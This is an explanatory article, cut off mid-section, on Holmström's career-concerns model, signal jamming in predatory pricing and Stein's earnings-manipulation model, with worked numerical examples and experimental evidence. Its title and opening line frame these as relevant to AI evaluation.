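# Career-concerns and signal-jamming models, and their use in thinking about AI evaluation

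## Holmström's career-concerns model, 1980 to 1982

Career-concerns models are economic models of people whose future pay depends on what others think of their ability. An agent, in the simplest case an employee, produces results that depend partly on ability, which nobody can see directly, and partly on effort, which only the agent can see. An observer, such as the labour market, uses the results to estimate the agent's ability, and that estimate determines the agent's later pay. The agent therefore has a reason to improve today's results even if nobody pays for them directly. Observers expect this and, in the basic model, allow for it by exactly the right amount, so the extra effort doesn't mislead them. Agents still make the effort because an agent who stopped would look less able than they are.

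Economists developed the career-concerns model in the early 1980s to explain why salaried managers might work hard without a bonus, and later applied the same idea to price wars and company earnings. The same structure can arise when a developer prepares an AI system for a test that customers or regulators will rely on.

### Fama's claim

The starting point was an old worry about large companies. Shareholders own them but hired managers run them, so a manager who slacks off or spends the firm's money on comforts bears only a small part of the cost. The usual remedy in economic theory is a contract that ties pay to results. Eugene Fama (1980), in *Agency Problems and the Theory of the Firm*, argued that the market for managers can make such contracts unnecessary. A manager's record is evidence of talent, so a bad year lowers the wage that any firm, including the current one, will offer afterwards.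 If the fall in future wages is worth at least as much as the damage to the firm, the manager bears the full cost of slacking and has no reason to do it. Fama called this "full ex post settling up".

He gave three conditions that together suffice. First, a manager's talent and taste for easy living must be uncertain and liable to change, so that employers have to infer them from performance. Second, employers must use that information rationally. Third, the wage revisions must carry enough weight to offset the temptation. He conceded that stating the third condition so generally "amounts to assuming the desired result".

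An example illustrates the last condition. Suppose a manager's expected product drifts at random from year to year, measured output equals that product plus noise, interest rates are zero, and each year's wage equals the best forecast from past output. The best forecast is a weighted average of output in all past years, with weights that sum to one and shrink by a constant factor for each year further back. With a factor of 0.4, a shortfall of 100 this year lowers next year's wage by 60, the wage after that by 24, the next by 9.6, and so on until the manager has repaid the full 100. Fama did not claim that this always happens. A manager close to retirement has too few wages left to lose, and a young one may have more at stake in reputation than the work is worth to the firm.

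Fama's argument lacked an explicit model of a manager choosing how hard to work. Bengt Holmström supplied one in April 1982, in a paper for a volume in honour of Lars Wahlbeck, the rector of a business school in Helsinki. In their survey *Assessing Managerial Ability*, Hermalin and Weisbach (2017) recall that the volume was so hard to find that students treasured their photocopies of the working paper. Most readers know the 1999 reprint, *Managerial Incentive Problems*, which has only minor corrections. Holmström finds that Fama's conclusion holds only under narrow assumptions.

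### The model

In each period the manager's output is the sum of ability, effort and noise:

y = η + a + ε

Ability, η, is for now a fixed number that nobody knows, including the manager. Everyone starts with the same belief about it, a bell curve with mean m. Noise, ε, is luck, drawn afresh each period from a bell curve centred on zero. Effort, a, is a hidden action, meaning a choice that affects the result but employers cannot see. It costs the manager c(a), and each further unit costs more than the last.

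Employers pay wages in advance, and no contract ties pay to output. Because employers are risk-neutral and compete for the manager, the wage equals the output they expect, which is their estimate of the manager's ability plus the effort they think the manager will make. If there were only one period, the manager would make no effort, having already been paid. With two periods, first-period output affects the second wage because employers use it to update their estimate of ability.

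To learn about ability from output, employers have to take effort out of it, and since they cannot see effort they need a belief about it. That belief is their conjecture, â. Subtracting it leaves z = y − â, which equals ability plus noise if the conjecture is right. They then combine z with what they believed before, weighting each by its precision. Precision is one divided by the variance, so a narrow bell curve has a high precision. If h is the precision of the earlier belief and k the precision of the noise, the new estimate of ability is

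(h × m + k × z) / (h + k)

This is Bayes' rule for normal distributions (bell curves). The new estimate lies between the old one and the new observation, closer to whichever is more precise. Its precision is h + k, so each observation makes employers more certain, by the same amount whether the result was good or bad.

Now take the manager's side. The manager treats â as fixed, because employers cannot see effort and so cannot revise â when effort changes. One more unit of effort raises output by one, z by one, and the estimate of ability by k/(h + k). The second wage rises by the same amount. That money arrives a period late, so the manager multiplies it by a discount factor β, a number below one. Effort is worth adding until its marginal cost reaches this gain:

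c′(a) = β × k / (h + k)

The condition no longer contains the conjecture, so the manager would choose the same effort whatever employers expected. Employers can therefore calculate the right â themselves. Economists call the result an equilibrium because the manager's choice is best given the conjecture, and the conjecture is correct.

Employers therefore estimate ability without bias. But they subtract the expected effort, â, whether or not the manager has exerted it, so a manager who coasts gets a lower estimate of ability. Holmström compared the manager's position to a rat race. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole later named this kind of behaviour signal jamming, and Jeremy Stein applied the same learning formula to share prices. The model does not require the manager to have private knowledge of their own ability. Daron Acemoglu (2024) points out in his MIT lectures, *Career Concerns and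 Multitasking*, that such knowledge would not change the effort they choose.

### A two-period example

Let the variances of ability and noise both be 1, so that employers put a weight of 0.5 on new output. Let effort a cost a²/2, so that its marginal cost is a, and let the discount factor be 0.9. Equilibrium effort is then 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Efficient effort is 1, where the marginal cost of effort equals the value of the output it adds. Acemoglu attributes the gap to the delay in the reward and to employers crediting only part of any rise in output to ability.

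If the manager stops working, the saving in effort cost is 0.45²/2, or about 0.101. Output falls by 0.45, but employers still subtract 0.45, so their estimate of ability drops by half the fall in output, or 0.225. The discounted loss of pay is 0.2025, twice the saving. Raising effort from 0.45 to the efficient level of 1 would also leave the manager worse off, because it would add about 0.40 in effort cost and only about 0.25 in discounted pay.

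The manager in this example comes out ahead because employers foresee the 0.45 of effort and add 0.45 to the first wage, while the work costs the manager 0.101. Employers include it only because the effort produces something they want. If the hidden effort only improved the measured result, no employer would pay for it in advance, and the 0.101 would be wasted. Holmström wrote about a case of this kind, in which students work hard for grades at a school that teaches them nothing useful.

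The manager works harder when one result can move opinion more. If the noise variance rises to 3, the weight on output falls to 0.25 and effort falls to 0.225. If the ability variance rises to 3 instead, the weight becomes 0.75 and effort becomes 0.675. The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) states the general result that a signal is less worth manipulating when it is noisy and more worth manipulating when the quality it measures is very uncertain.

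With a longer career, the return to effort includes later wages, and effort declines over time. With three periods and the same numbers, effort is 0.72, then 0.30, then zero. With an endless career, it starts at 1.56, well above the efficient level, and falls to 1.23, 1.04 and 0.90 over the next three periods. By the tenth period it is about 0.53, and it keeps falling towards zero. Because ability is fixed, employers become surer of it with each observation, and each new one changes their estimate less. Effort's influence on that estimate therefore shrinks towards zero. Acemoglu suggests comparing assistant professors with tenured ones. The decline depends only on how many periods have passed, so a run of good or bad luck does not change how hard the manager works.

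These figures use a corrected formula. In *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, Sander Heinsalu (2018) found that the published condition for fixed ability counts the return to effort from one period too early, when the manager has already received that period's wage. The published condition would give a first-period effort of 2.56. The correction does not change the qualitative results.

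### Ability that keeps changing

A lasting incentive needs lasting uncertainty. Holmström therefore let ability drift, adding a random shock to it every period. Output teaches employers something about ability while the shocks make part of what they knew out of date, and after a time the two balance and the precision of their belief stops changing. In this stationary state employers form each new estimate by putting a constant weight μ on the old estimate and 1 − μ on the latest output. The weight depends only on r, the variance of the ability shocks divided by the variance of the noise:

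μ = 1 + r/2 − √(r²/4 + r)

An extra unit of effort now raises the next estimate by 1 − μ. A share μ of that survives into the estimate after it, a share μ² into the one after that, and so on. Adding up the effects on all future wages, each discounted by how far off it is, gives the condition for stationary effort:

c′(a) = β(1 − μ) / (1 − βμ)

If ability shocks and noise have equal variance, r is 1 and μ is about 0.38. With a discount factor of 0.9 and the same effort cost as before, effort settles at about 0.85. This is much closer to the efficient level of 1 than the two-period manager's effort of 0.45.

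In Proposition 1, Holmström shows that stationary effort never exceeds the efficient level, and that it is closer to that level when the manager is more patient, ability fluctuates more, or output is less noisy. More fluctuation in ability and less noise in output both make employers react faster, so the manager is rewarded sooner and less of the reward is lost to discounting. If the shocks to ability have a hundredth of the variance of the noise, effort drops to about 0.46. With equal variances and a discount factor of 0.99, it rises to 0.98.

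If employers start out knowing less about a manager than they will in the long run, which Holmström thought was the usual case, the manager's effort starts above its stationary level and falls toward it. If they start out knowing more, effort rises toward that level.

### When Fama is right

When the discount factor is 1, the stationary condition becomes c′(a) = 1, so effort is efficient for any μ below one. This is Fama's example with a choice of effort added. Fama's shrinking factor is Holmström's μ, and the weights 1 − μ, μ(1 − μ), μ²(1 − μ) and so on sum to one, so the manager eventually receives everything an extra unit of effort produces.

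Heinsalu shows that a manager who lives forever and does not discount has infinite total utility, so no choice of effort is strictly best. It is therefore safer to read Fama's case as a limit rather than literally, with stationary effort approaching the efficient level as managers become more patient. Heinsalu's correction also removes a contrast that Holmström found striking, between efficient effort when ability drifts even slightly and no effort when it is fixed. Without discounting, the return to effort under fixed ability adds up to infinity, so the two cases cannot be compared that way.

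Fama's result therefore holds only if managers are risk-neutral and do not discount the future, output is linear in ability and effort, and learning about ability has reached a stationary state. Before then, effort can be too high or too low even without discounting, and learning takes longer to reach that state when output is noisy. Risk aversion is the most obvious reason to want a contract, because a manager whose wage follows reputation bears all the risk of changes in that reputation.

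The efficiency result depends on output being linear in ability. Suppose instead that output is f(η) + a for some curved function f, and that there is no noise, so employers react fully after one period. The return to effort is then the average ratio of the slope of f at next period's ability to its slope at this period's ability, which need not be one. If f is the exponential function and ability shocks have a variance of 1, the return is about 1.65, and a manager who does not discount works 65 per cent harder than efficiency requires. Something similar happens when firms give the most important jobs to the people they think most able. Pay then rises faster than ability, so a better reputation is worth more to a manager than the output that produced it.

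The additive form also gives Holmström's model a single equilibrium, because effort shifts output without changing how much it reveals about ability. According to *Robust Contracting with Career Concerns* (2025), when effort does change how much output reveals, the manager's incentive to work depends on how much effort employers expect. There can then be several equilibria, and the same manager may work hard in one and shirk in another.

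The theory gives no general reason to expect career concerns to produce the right amount of effort, rather than too little or too much. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) gave more attention to the possibility of too much effort than he had in 1982. He said career incentives can be strong enough to make financial ones unnecessary, and can also be so strong that employees waste their time pandering to superiors. He saw basing promotion and pay on seniority as one way firms deliberately weaken career incentives.

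### Risk-taking

Holmström also found that career concerns create a problem when managers choose a firm's investments. Without career concerns, a large firm could pay a flat salary and ask its manager to pick the best projects, and the manager would have no reason to do anything else. But a project's outcome is also evidence about the manager who picked it. The firm cannot insure the manager against that evidence with a flat salary, because competitors will bid away anyone whose reputation rises.

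Suppose a manager is talented with probability 0.5, and a project succeeds with probability 0.8 under a talented manager and 0.4 under an untalented one. Its overall chance of success is 0.6. By Bayes' rule, success raises the probability that the manager is talented to 0.67, and failure lowers it to 0.25. The average of these, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is 0.5, the same as the starting probability, and this holds for any project. If pay is proportional to the probability of talent, a risk-neutral manager does not care which project goes ahead and may as well propose the best one. A risk-averse manager would prefer not to invest at all, because a project makes pay uncertain without raising its expected value. Superiors can check the details of any project the manager proposes, but they cannot disprove a claim that nothing worthwhile turned up.

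The manager worries about a different risk from the one that matters to the firm. If the project had a 0.6 chance of success whoever ran it, its outcome would reveal nothing about the manager's talent, so the manager would not mind the risk, but the firm would value the project just as before. According to Hermalin and Weisbach, when the market knows how risky each project is, a manager may choose the riskiest regardless of its expected return, because a very noisy outcome reveals little about ability. Holmström thought stock options might bring the manager's interests closer to the firm's, because they give the manager a share of the gains without the losses, but he did not prove this.

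In Holmström's last example, superiors can no longer check the project's odds of success, and the manager is risk-neutral. The single project gains or loses 1. An untalented manager succeeds half the time. A talented one succeeds with probability s, which can be anything from 0 to 1, and only the manager learns its value. Managers do not know whether they are talented. The firm wants to invest whenever s is at least 0.5.

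Suppose employers expect the manager to follow that rule. They then judge results on the assumption that projects that go ahead have an average s of 0.75. A manager whose s is 0.5 will succeed half the time. If employers initially think the manager is as likely to be talented as not, the manager's reputation rises to 0.60 after a success and falls to 0.33 after a failure. The average is 0.47, lower than the 0.50 the manager would keep by not investing. The manager therefore invests only if s is at least 0.75. Employers who foresee this expect an average s of 0.875 among the remaining projects, so the manager raises the threshold to 0.875. The threshold keeps rising toward 1, and in the only equilibrium the manager never invests. Holmström compared this to George Akerlof's "lemons" model, in which buyers who cannot tell good used cars from bad ones drive the good ones off the market.

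Holmström did not think real firms need be so paralysed. Managers may gamble on their reputation if pay rises faster than reputation, and those who know they are better than the market believes may take risks to prove it. But he suggested that the problem might help explain why firms have such detailed, centralised procedures for approving investments. These procedures may serve as much to assess the manager fairly as to control which projects go ahead.

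## Signal jamming in predatory pricing and corporate earnings, 1986 to 1989

Signal jamming is a costly hidden action meant to distort an observer's inference. Holmström's manager takes such an action to look more able, and a firm can take one to make a competitor's prospects look worse than they are. Fudenberg and Tirole (1986), in *A "Signal-Jamming" Theory of Predation*, used this idea to explain predatory pricing, in which an established firm gives up profit for a time to drive out a rival. In 1989 Jeremy Stein applied the idea to managers who inflate this year's earnings at the expense of later ones.

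### Predatory pricing

For a long time many economists doubted that predatory pricing made sense. Bolton, Brodley and Riordan, in *Predatory Pricing*, trace the doubts to John McGee's 1958 study of the antitrust case against Standard Oil. McGee argued that a price war costs a large firm more than a small one, because the large firm sells more. Lenders will lend an efficient rival enough to survive the war, and if the rival fails anyway, someone can reopen its plant once prices rise again. This argument assumes that everyone knows how profitable the rival would be in normal times. Economists dropped that assumption in the theories they developed in the 1980s.

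In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, an entrant has begun selling in an incumbent's market but does not know how profitable it will be there. It uses its current profit to decide whether to stay. The incumbent would earn more alone, so it has a reason to depress that profit, for instance with secret discounts. Low profit may then mean that the entrant cannot do well in the market, or only that the incumbent has interfered. The incumbent is the agent here, the entrant is the observer, and the entrant's profitability takes the place of ability.

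Fudenberg and Tirole make the incumbent's characteristics common knowledge. According to Rasmusen's *Signal Jamming and Limit Pricing* (1997), the incumbent in the original signal-jamming models, like the entrant, does not know the size of the market, so its only private information is how much it has interfered.

Signal jamming differs from theories of reputation, in which rivals learn about the predator from its behaviour. An incumbent that operates in many cities may fight one entrant at a loss so that firms elsewhere expect the same treatment. Bolton and colleagues give the example of the Bell telephone company, which kept its prices in Madison, Wisconsin, low for 13 years as a "dire warning" to anyone thinking of entering other cities. That strategy works only if other firms notice the low prices. Signal jamming needs secrecy, because an entrant that could measure how much the predator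 had reduced its profit would add that amount back and judge the market correctly. The American Tobacco Company, for example, hid its price cuts by secretly controlling supposedly independent firms that undersold its rivals in their own territory.

### A numerical illustration

The following example is a simplified illustration, not Fudenberg and Tirole's own model. The entrant's first-period profit is

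y = θ − s + ε

where θ is its true profitability, s is the hidden price cut, measured by the profit it costs the entrant, and ε is noise. The entrant starts with the belief that θ has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1, and the noise also has a variance of 1. It leaves if its estimate of θ falls below zero. Exit is worth 2 to the incumbent, and a cut of size s costs the incumbent s²/2.

The entrant expects a cut of ŝ and adds it back to its profit. Because the variances are equal, it gives equal weight to its earlier belief and the corrected profit, as employers did in the two-period example of Holmström's model. Its estimate is therefore the average of 0.5 and y + ŝ, and it leaves when this estimate is negative, which happens when y + ŝ is below −0.5. If it has guessed the cut correctly, y + ŝ equals θ + ε, which has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 2, and the chance of exit is 24 per cent.

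The incumbent takes ŝ as fixed. A slightly deeper cut raises the probability of exit by about 0.22 per unit, the height of the bell curve for θ + ε at the point where the entrant exits. Since exit is worth 2 to the incumbent, the marginal gain is about 0.44. The marginal cost of a cut is s, so the incumbent cuts by about 0.44, at a total cost of about 0.10.

The entrant still exits 24 per cent of the time, the same as without predation. The incumbent would be better off if it could credibly promise not to cut. But if it stopped cutting without such a promise, the entrant would still add back 0.44, overestimate the market, and exit only about 15 per cent of the time. The incumbent would save 0.10 by not cutting and lose 0.17 from the less frequent exit. If exit were worth 4 to the incumbent instead of 2, the cut would double to 0.88, and the entrant would still exit 24 per cent of the time.

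An investigator who compared exit rates would find no effect, even though the incumbent cut its price only to cause exit. The harm may come earlier, when a firm decides whether to enter, because the firm can foresee that predation will lower its expected first-period profit from 0.5 to 0.06. Suppose an entrant who stays earns θ on average in the second period, because the incumbent has nothing left to gain from a price cut. Counting the option to leave, an entrant can then expect to earn about 1.10 over the two periods without predation and 0.66 with it. If entry costs 0.8, predation keeps the firm out.

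Customers, meanwhile, pay less during the price cut, so the overall effect on welfare could be positive or negative. Rey, Spiegel and Stahl (2025) also allow for the possibility that recurrent predation improves welfare in *A Dynamic Model of Predation*, where an incumbent may face one entrant after another.

### When the entrant can see the price cut

An incumbent can also interfere openly. An entrant often tries a new product in a few cities before launching it everywhere, and an open price war in those cities makes the trial uninformative. The entrant knows what the incumbent is doing but cannot learn how many customers would buy its product at normal prices. This is one form of test-market predation, though Bolton and colleagues use that term for secret discounts and call open ones "signal jamming". Despite those labels, it is the secret discounts that share their logic with Holmström's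 model.

They illustrate the problem with an entrant who thinks demand is high with probability 0.3 and low with probability 0.7. A plant costs $30,000 and would earn an operating profit of $50,000 if demand is high and $10,000 if it is low. Expected operating profit is $22,000, so the entrant would not build without more information. A market test costs $5,000. If the test reveals demand, the entrant builds only when demand is high and makes $20,000 on the plant, for an average gain of $6,000 before subtracting the cost of the test. The entrant therefore runs the test if it expects to learn demand from it. If it expects the incumbent to spoil the test, it neither tests nor builds, so the incumbent prevents entry that would otherwise have happened 30 per cent of the time.

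Open interference can thus change the outcome without deceiving anyone, unlike the hidden cut in the previous example. It helps the incumbent only if an entrant who learns nothing stays out. If the chance of high demand were 0.6, the entrant would expect an operating profit of $34,000 and would build the plant without any test. Spoiling the test would then hurt the incumbent, because the entrant would come in even when demand was low.

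Bolton and colleagues apply this analysis to the American coffee market of the 1970s. General Foods, the maker of Maxwell House, had 43 per cent of sales in the eastern United States. In 1971 Procter & Gamble began to test its Folger brand, already popular in the West, in a few eastern cities. General Foods responded by selling Maxwell House below its average variable cost in those cities, and at times below the cost of the unprocessed beans. In Syracuse the price stayed below variable cost in seven of nine successive quarters. General Foods also launched a second brand there, Horizon, in packaging that imitated Folger's.

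Procter & Gamble usually waited for its test markets to settle before expanding, and it took eight years to complete its entry into the East. Economists who had testified for the Federal Trade Commission's lawyers later attributed part of the delay to the distorted tests. The Commission dismissed the case in 1984. It treated the whole country as the relevant market and concluded that General Foods, with only 24 per cent of sales there, lacked market power.

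The delay fits the theory, but Procter & Gamble might have held back even with perfect knowledge of demand if it expected General Foods to start a price war in every new city. The internal documents that Bolton and colleagues cite show that General Foods wanted to delay Folger, which is consistent with both explanations.

### Stein's model of corporate earnings

Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, asked whether concern for the share price makes managers short-sighted. Investors use current earnings to forecast later ones, so managers have a reason to inflate current earnings. They can put off spending that investors cannot separate from ordinary costs, such as extra staff to look after clients, or charge high prices now and lose market share later. Putting off a new factory would work poorly, because investors can see whether the firm has built it.

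A firm's natural earnings, the ones it would report if managers did not interfere, have a lasting part and a temporary part. The lasting part drifts from year to year, like changing ability in Holmström's model, and neither managers nor investors observe the two parts separately. Managers can add an amount b to this year's earnings by borrowing from next year's, at a cost of c(b) next year. Reported earnings in year t are therefore

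eₜ = natural earnings + bₜ − c(bₜ₋₁)

The cost rises faster as b increases, because managers first sacrifice the projects that earn least. The marginal cost of the first unit, c′(0), is 1 + r, where r is the return that shareholders require. (In Holmström's formula for stationary weights, r stood for a ratio of variances.) Any borrowing therefore reduces the firm's long-run value, so the best amount of this hidden action is zero, whereas some effort was desirable in Holmström's model.

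The firm pays out all its earnings each year. Managers then sell a fraction π of their shares at the market price P and keep the rest. They choose b to maximise

eₜ + πPₜ + (1 − π) × eₜ₊₁ / (1 + r)

This leaves out earnings after next year, because this year's borrowing does not affect them. Stein suggests that π might be above zero because a takeover might force managers to sell, the firm might need to issue new shares, or the managers' pay might depend on the share price.

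Investors expect a constant amount of borrowing each year. They subtract it from reported earnings, add back the cost of last year's borrowing, and forecast future earnings from a weighted average of the corrected figures. The weight on the latest year, α₀, equals 1 − μ, where μ is Holmström's stationary weight on past beliefs. α₀ is therefore higher when lasting shocks are large relative to temporary ones.

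Now suppose managers borrow one more dollar than investors expect. It has three effects:

- This year's earnings rise by 1.
- Investors mistake the dollar for natural earnings and raise their forecast for every future year by α₀. A lasting stream of α₀ a year is worth α₀/r, so the share price rises by that amount, and managers collect a fraction π of it.
- Next year's earnings fall by c′(b). Managers bear only a fraction 1 − π of this, discounted by 1 + r.

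At the managers' best choice the gains equal the loss:

1 + πα₀/r = (1 − π) × c′(b) / (1 + r)

Rearranging gives Stein's result:

c′(b) = [(1 + r)/(1 − π)] × [1 + πα₀/r]

If managers sell no shares, π is zero, c′(b) equals 1 + r, and they do not borrow. Otherwise they borrow too much, and they borrow more when they sell more shares or when investors put more weight on current earnings.

The effect can be large even when managers sell few shares. If r is 0.1, π is 0.02 and α₀ is 0.5, its value when lasting shocks have half the variance of temporary ones, the right-hand side is about 1.23. Managers then give up every hidden project that returns less than about 23 per cent, although shareholders would want any project that returns more than 10 per cent. The effect is this large because investors treat half of an extra dollar of earnings as permanent, and 50 cents a year for ever adds five dollars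 to the firm's market value at a 10 per cent discount rate. Managers who sell 2 per cent of the shares gain ten cents of that increase. If they sell 5 per cent, the required return rises to about 45 per cent.

Investors correct for the borrowing they expect, as Holmström's employers correct for the effort they expect. A manager who borrowed less than they expect would therefore lower the firm's market value by five dollars for every dollar of borrowing given up. Stein compares this to a prisoner's dilemma. Managers and investors would both prefer no borrowing and no correction, but if investors stopped correcting, managers would still borrow.

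### Jensen's objections

Stein argues that managers will try to fool an efficient market even though they do not succeed. Investors correct for the borrowing they expect, not for what a particular manager does, so each manager gains from exceeding the expected amount. Stein was responding to a view he attributes to the financial economist Michael Jensen, that managers who want a high share price have no reason to harm the firm's long-run interests, because an efficient market cannot be fooled systematically. On that view, managers are short-sighted only when they own too little stock to care about its price, or when they misunderstand what determines it. In Stein's model, more concern for the current share price makes managers more short-sighted.

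Jensen also cited a 1985 study by John McConnell and Chris Muscarella, which found that, outside the oil industry, share prices rise when companies announce more capital spending. He concluded that the market values long-term investment, and that managers who want a high share price therefore have no reason to cut it. Stein agrees that the price rise is evidence against a short-sighted market but rejects the second conclusion, because prices can rise on these announcements even when managers underinvest. If managers approve only projects that return at least 23 per cent, investors learn from an announcement that the firm has found an unusually good one, so the price should rise by more than it would if managers approved everything above 10 per cent.

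The third objection concerned young companies such as the biotechnology firm Genentech, which had high share prices while investing heavily and making losses. Stein replies that current earnings are a poor guide to the future of a firm whose main product does not exist yet. Investors therefore put little weight on them, so managers gain little by inflating them. A money manager told Stein that analysts joked about not worrying about such firms' current earnings until they turned positive. If α₀ is 0.1 instead of 0.5 in the example above, the required return drops from 23 to about 14 per cent.

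The same reasoning suggests that mergers could do harm. A mature company's current earnings are a good guide to its future, so its managers are under pressure to keep them high. If it buys a biotechnology firm, they may take money from the laboratory to keep earnings up. Stein suggests that this may be one reason some companies are worth more after a break-up. A merger could also help by lowering π, because a mature business with spare cash can pay for research without issuing shares.

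Jensen and Stein also disagreed about takeovers. Jensen thought the threat of one disciplines managers who would otherwise spend shareholders' money on themselves. In Stein's model, the same threat raises π and makes managers sacrifice good projects. After companies go private in debt-financed buyouts, they tend to cut costs and investment more than other companies do. Jensen's side could see these cuts as eliminating waste, but Stein pointed out that some of the lost projects may have been worth keeping. Some of those projects would appear in the accounts only as operating expenses, so cutting them would look like improved efficiency.

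Stein's replies show that Jensen's evidence does not rule out short-sighted behaviour, but they do not show that such behaviour is common or costly. They also make the theory hard to test, because managers are least likely to sacrifice the investments that accounts measure best. A firm could therefore look healthy by every conventional measure while it cut back on investments that accounts measure less well.

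### Signalling and signal jamming

Managers may also inflate earnings to signal. In a signalling model, an agent with private information makes a visible sacrifice that would be too great for agents with worse prospects. The managers of a sound firm might pay a large dividend, or take on debt to buy back shares, because a weaker firm could not afford to. Signal jamming requires no private information, but it requires an action that the observer cannot see. Stein considered the two theories complementary, since a firm with no hidden investments to cut may still have private information to reveal, and vice versa.

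Rasmusen combines the two in one model. An incumbent knows whether its market is large or small. A potential rival sees only the incumbent's revenue and could make a profit only in a large market. The incumbent's behaviour depends on how much more it would earn as a monopolist and on how likely the rival thinks a small market is:

- If a monopoly is worth little more than a share of the market, the incumbent hides nothing.
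- If a monopoly is worth more and the market is probably small, an incumbent in a large market holds its revenue down to what a small market would produce. The rival learns nothing and stays out.
- If a large market is more likely, modest revenue no longer reliably keeps the rival out. When a monopoly is also very valuable, an incumbent whose market really is small may cut its revenue further, to a level that occurs only in small markets, in order to prove that it is not jamming.

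When the value of a monopoly is intermediate and a large market is fairly likely, the incumbent and the rival both randomize. The incumbent sometimes hides a large market, and the rival sometimes enters despite modest revenue.

Stein thought signal jamming might be more wasteful than signalling. Signalling is costly, but it gives investors new information, and more accurate share prices may direct capital to better uses. In Stein's model of signal jamming, investors correct reported earnings for what managers have borrowed from future earnings. They end up knowing exactly what they would have known without the borrowing, but the firm still loses the projects that managers gave up to do it.

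## Evidence, and observers who cannot fully correct, 1992 to 2026

In the models of Holmström, Fudenberg and Tirole, and Stein, agents distort their results, and observers expect the distortion and allow for it. Evidence that people inflate results supports only the claim about agents. The claim about observers is harder to test, because researchers who study real labour and stock markets rarely know what employers or investors believed.

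### Executives' pay and spending

In *Optimal Incentive Contracts in the Presence of Career Concerns* (1991, final version 1992), Gibbons and Murphy tested the prediction that firms tie executives' pay more closely to results as retirement approaches. Career concerns weaken in those years, so a firm that wants to keep an executive's total incentive steady should strengthen the incentive from pay. Suppose the firm wants a manager to gain 60 cents from every extra dollar of output. A young manager who already expects 20 cents of that in higher future pay needs a bonus of only 40 cents, while one about to retire needs the full 60. Gibbons and Murphy compared chief executives' pay with their companies' stock-market performance and found support for the prediction.

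The finding suggests that firms treat career concerns as an incentive that weakens as executives age. It does not show whether the labour market estimates ability correctly. The pattern could also arise because older executives have fewer years in which to spend a reward, so a given sum may motivate them less.

In *Does Executive Compensation Affect Investment?*, Murphy and Gibbons looked for short-sighted behaviour among executives who were about to leave. They found that spending on research and advertising tended to be largest in a chief executive's final years. This counts against the simple prediction that departing executives will cut spending that pays off only later, because their bonuses often depend on accounting earnings. It is weaker evidence against Stein's model, in which managers sacrifice spending that investors cannot separate from ordinary costs, since companies often report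 research and advertising separately.

John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). About 80 per cent said they would cut spending on things such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target, and 55 per cent would delay a new project even if the delay cost the firm some value. These answers fit Stein's prediction of short-termism, but they cover only the managers' side, and executives might answer the same way if they fooled investors every quarter.

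### Laboratory labour markets

In a laboratory, researchers can control what observers see and ask them what they believe. Koch, Morgenstern and Raab (2005), in *An experimental test of career concerns*, did this with 84 participants, mostly students. In each group of seven, three people played managers and four played firms for 12 rounds. Each manager had an ability between 0 and 19, drawn at random and unknown to everyone. The manager chose an effort level in the same range, and higher effort cost more. Firms saw only the sum of ability and effort before they bid for the manager. The winning firm earned the manager's ability minus the wage, so it gained nothing from effort. In a control version, firms also saw ability, so managers had no reason to make an effort.

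The theory predicts zero effort in the control version. When ability is hidden, it allows any effort from 0 to 12, because abilities have a minimum and a maximum and Bayes' rule does not determine what firms should believe after a result outside the expected range. If firms take a result below that range as a sign of the lowest ability and one above it as a sign of the highest, the theory predicts an effort of exactly 12.

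Managers' average effort was 8.13 when their ability was hidden and 4.19 in the control, where it was revealed. They chose zero effort 17 per cent of the time when ability was hidden and 46 per cent of the time in the control. Since some managers made an effort even when it could not help them, career concerns can account for only about half of the 8.13.

The experiment also tested the firms, which were the observers. When ability was hidden, an extra unit of effort raised the average wage offer by 0.39 and an extra unit of ability by 0.36, so firms rewarded the two almost equally. When firms could see ability, they paid for it and ignored effort. Firms that could not see ability later guessed that managers had chosen an average effort of 9.88, which was close to the actual average. These firms lost money in the early rounds and then roughly broke even, as expected if they had learned to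 correct for effort.

Their correction was imperfect. Managers nearly always took the highest of four bids, which tended to come from a firm that had overestimated the manager's ability. This "winner's curse" was mild, according to the published version of the study, *Career concerns incentives* (2009). Overall, the experiment supports the equilibrium logic as well as the claim that people manipulate results.

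An earlier experiment, reported in *Career Concerns in a Simple Experimental Labour Market* (Irlenbusch and Sliwka, 2003), found the opposite. It also had groups of three managers and four firms, but the firms paid a wage before the managers chose their effort, and the firms profited from that effort. First-period effort averaged 5.50 with ability revealed and 3.56 with ability hidden. Koch and colleagues attribute the difference to gift exchange. A manager can repay a generous wage with hard work, and a firm that knows the manager's ability can tell. Real employers do value effort, so greater transparency could make people work harder even though it removes their reason to jam the signal.

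### When gaming ability is unknown

In the later experiment, an extra unit of output raised firms' offers by less than half a unit. The simple model predicts a full unit, because it assumes firms know how much effort to subtract. Of the 24 people who played firms in the hidden version, 14 said they thought managers had chosen very different effort levels. A firm that sees an output of 15 may be unable to tell whether it reflects an ability of 15 or an ability of 5 plus an effort of 10, so it has reason to respond cautiously.

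To correct exactly, an observer must know an agent's costs and aims well enough to work out the hidden action. This is possible even when agents differ. *Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns* (Yildirim, 2026) extends Holmström's model and lets effort cost some agents more than others. Everyone knows each agent's costs, so employers can subtract the right amount for each.

If the differences are hidden, the observer can no longer correct each result for inflation. Suppose half of all candidates inflate a test score by 6 points and the other half do not inflate it. An examiner who subtracts the average of 3 gets the group's average right but underrates every honest candidate by 3 points and overrates all the others by 3. A high score may reflect high ability or high gaming ability (how easily an agent can inflate a result).

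Paul Fischer and Robert Verrecchia (2000) analysed a version of this problem in which investors do not know how much a manager cares about the share price. *Muddled Information* (2019), by Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik, gave more general conditions under which higher stakes make results less informative. Agents who are good at gaming respond more to the higher stakes than others do, so results depend more on gaming ability and less on the quality the observer wants to know. In Holmström's basic model, by contrast, higher stakes increase effort but employers learn just as much about ability.

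### Committing to use less of the data

An observer who cannot remove the distortion may be able to discourage it. Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, consider an observer who uses a result x to make a decision y, such as the size of a loan, by the rule

y = βx + β₀

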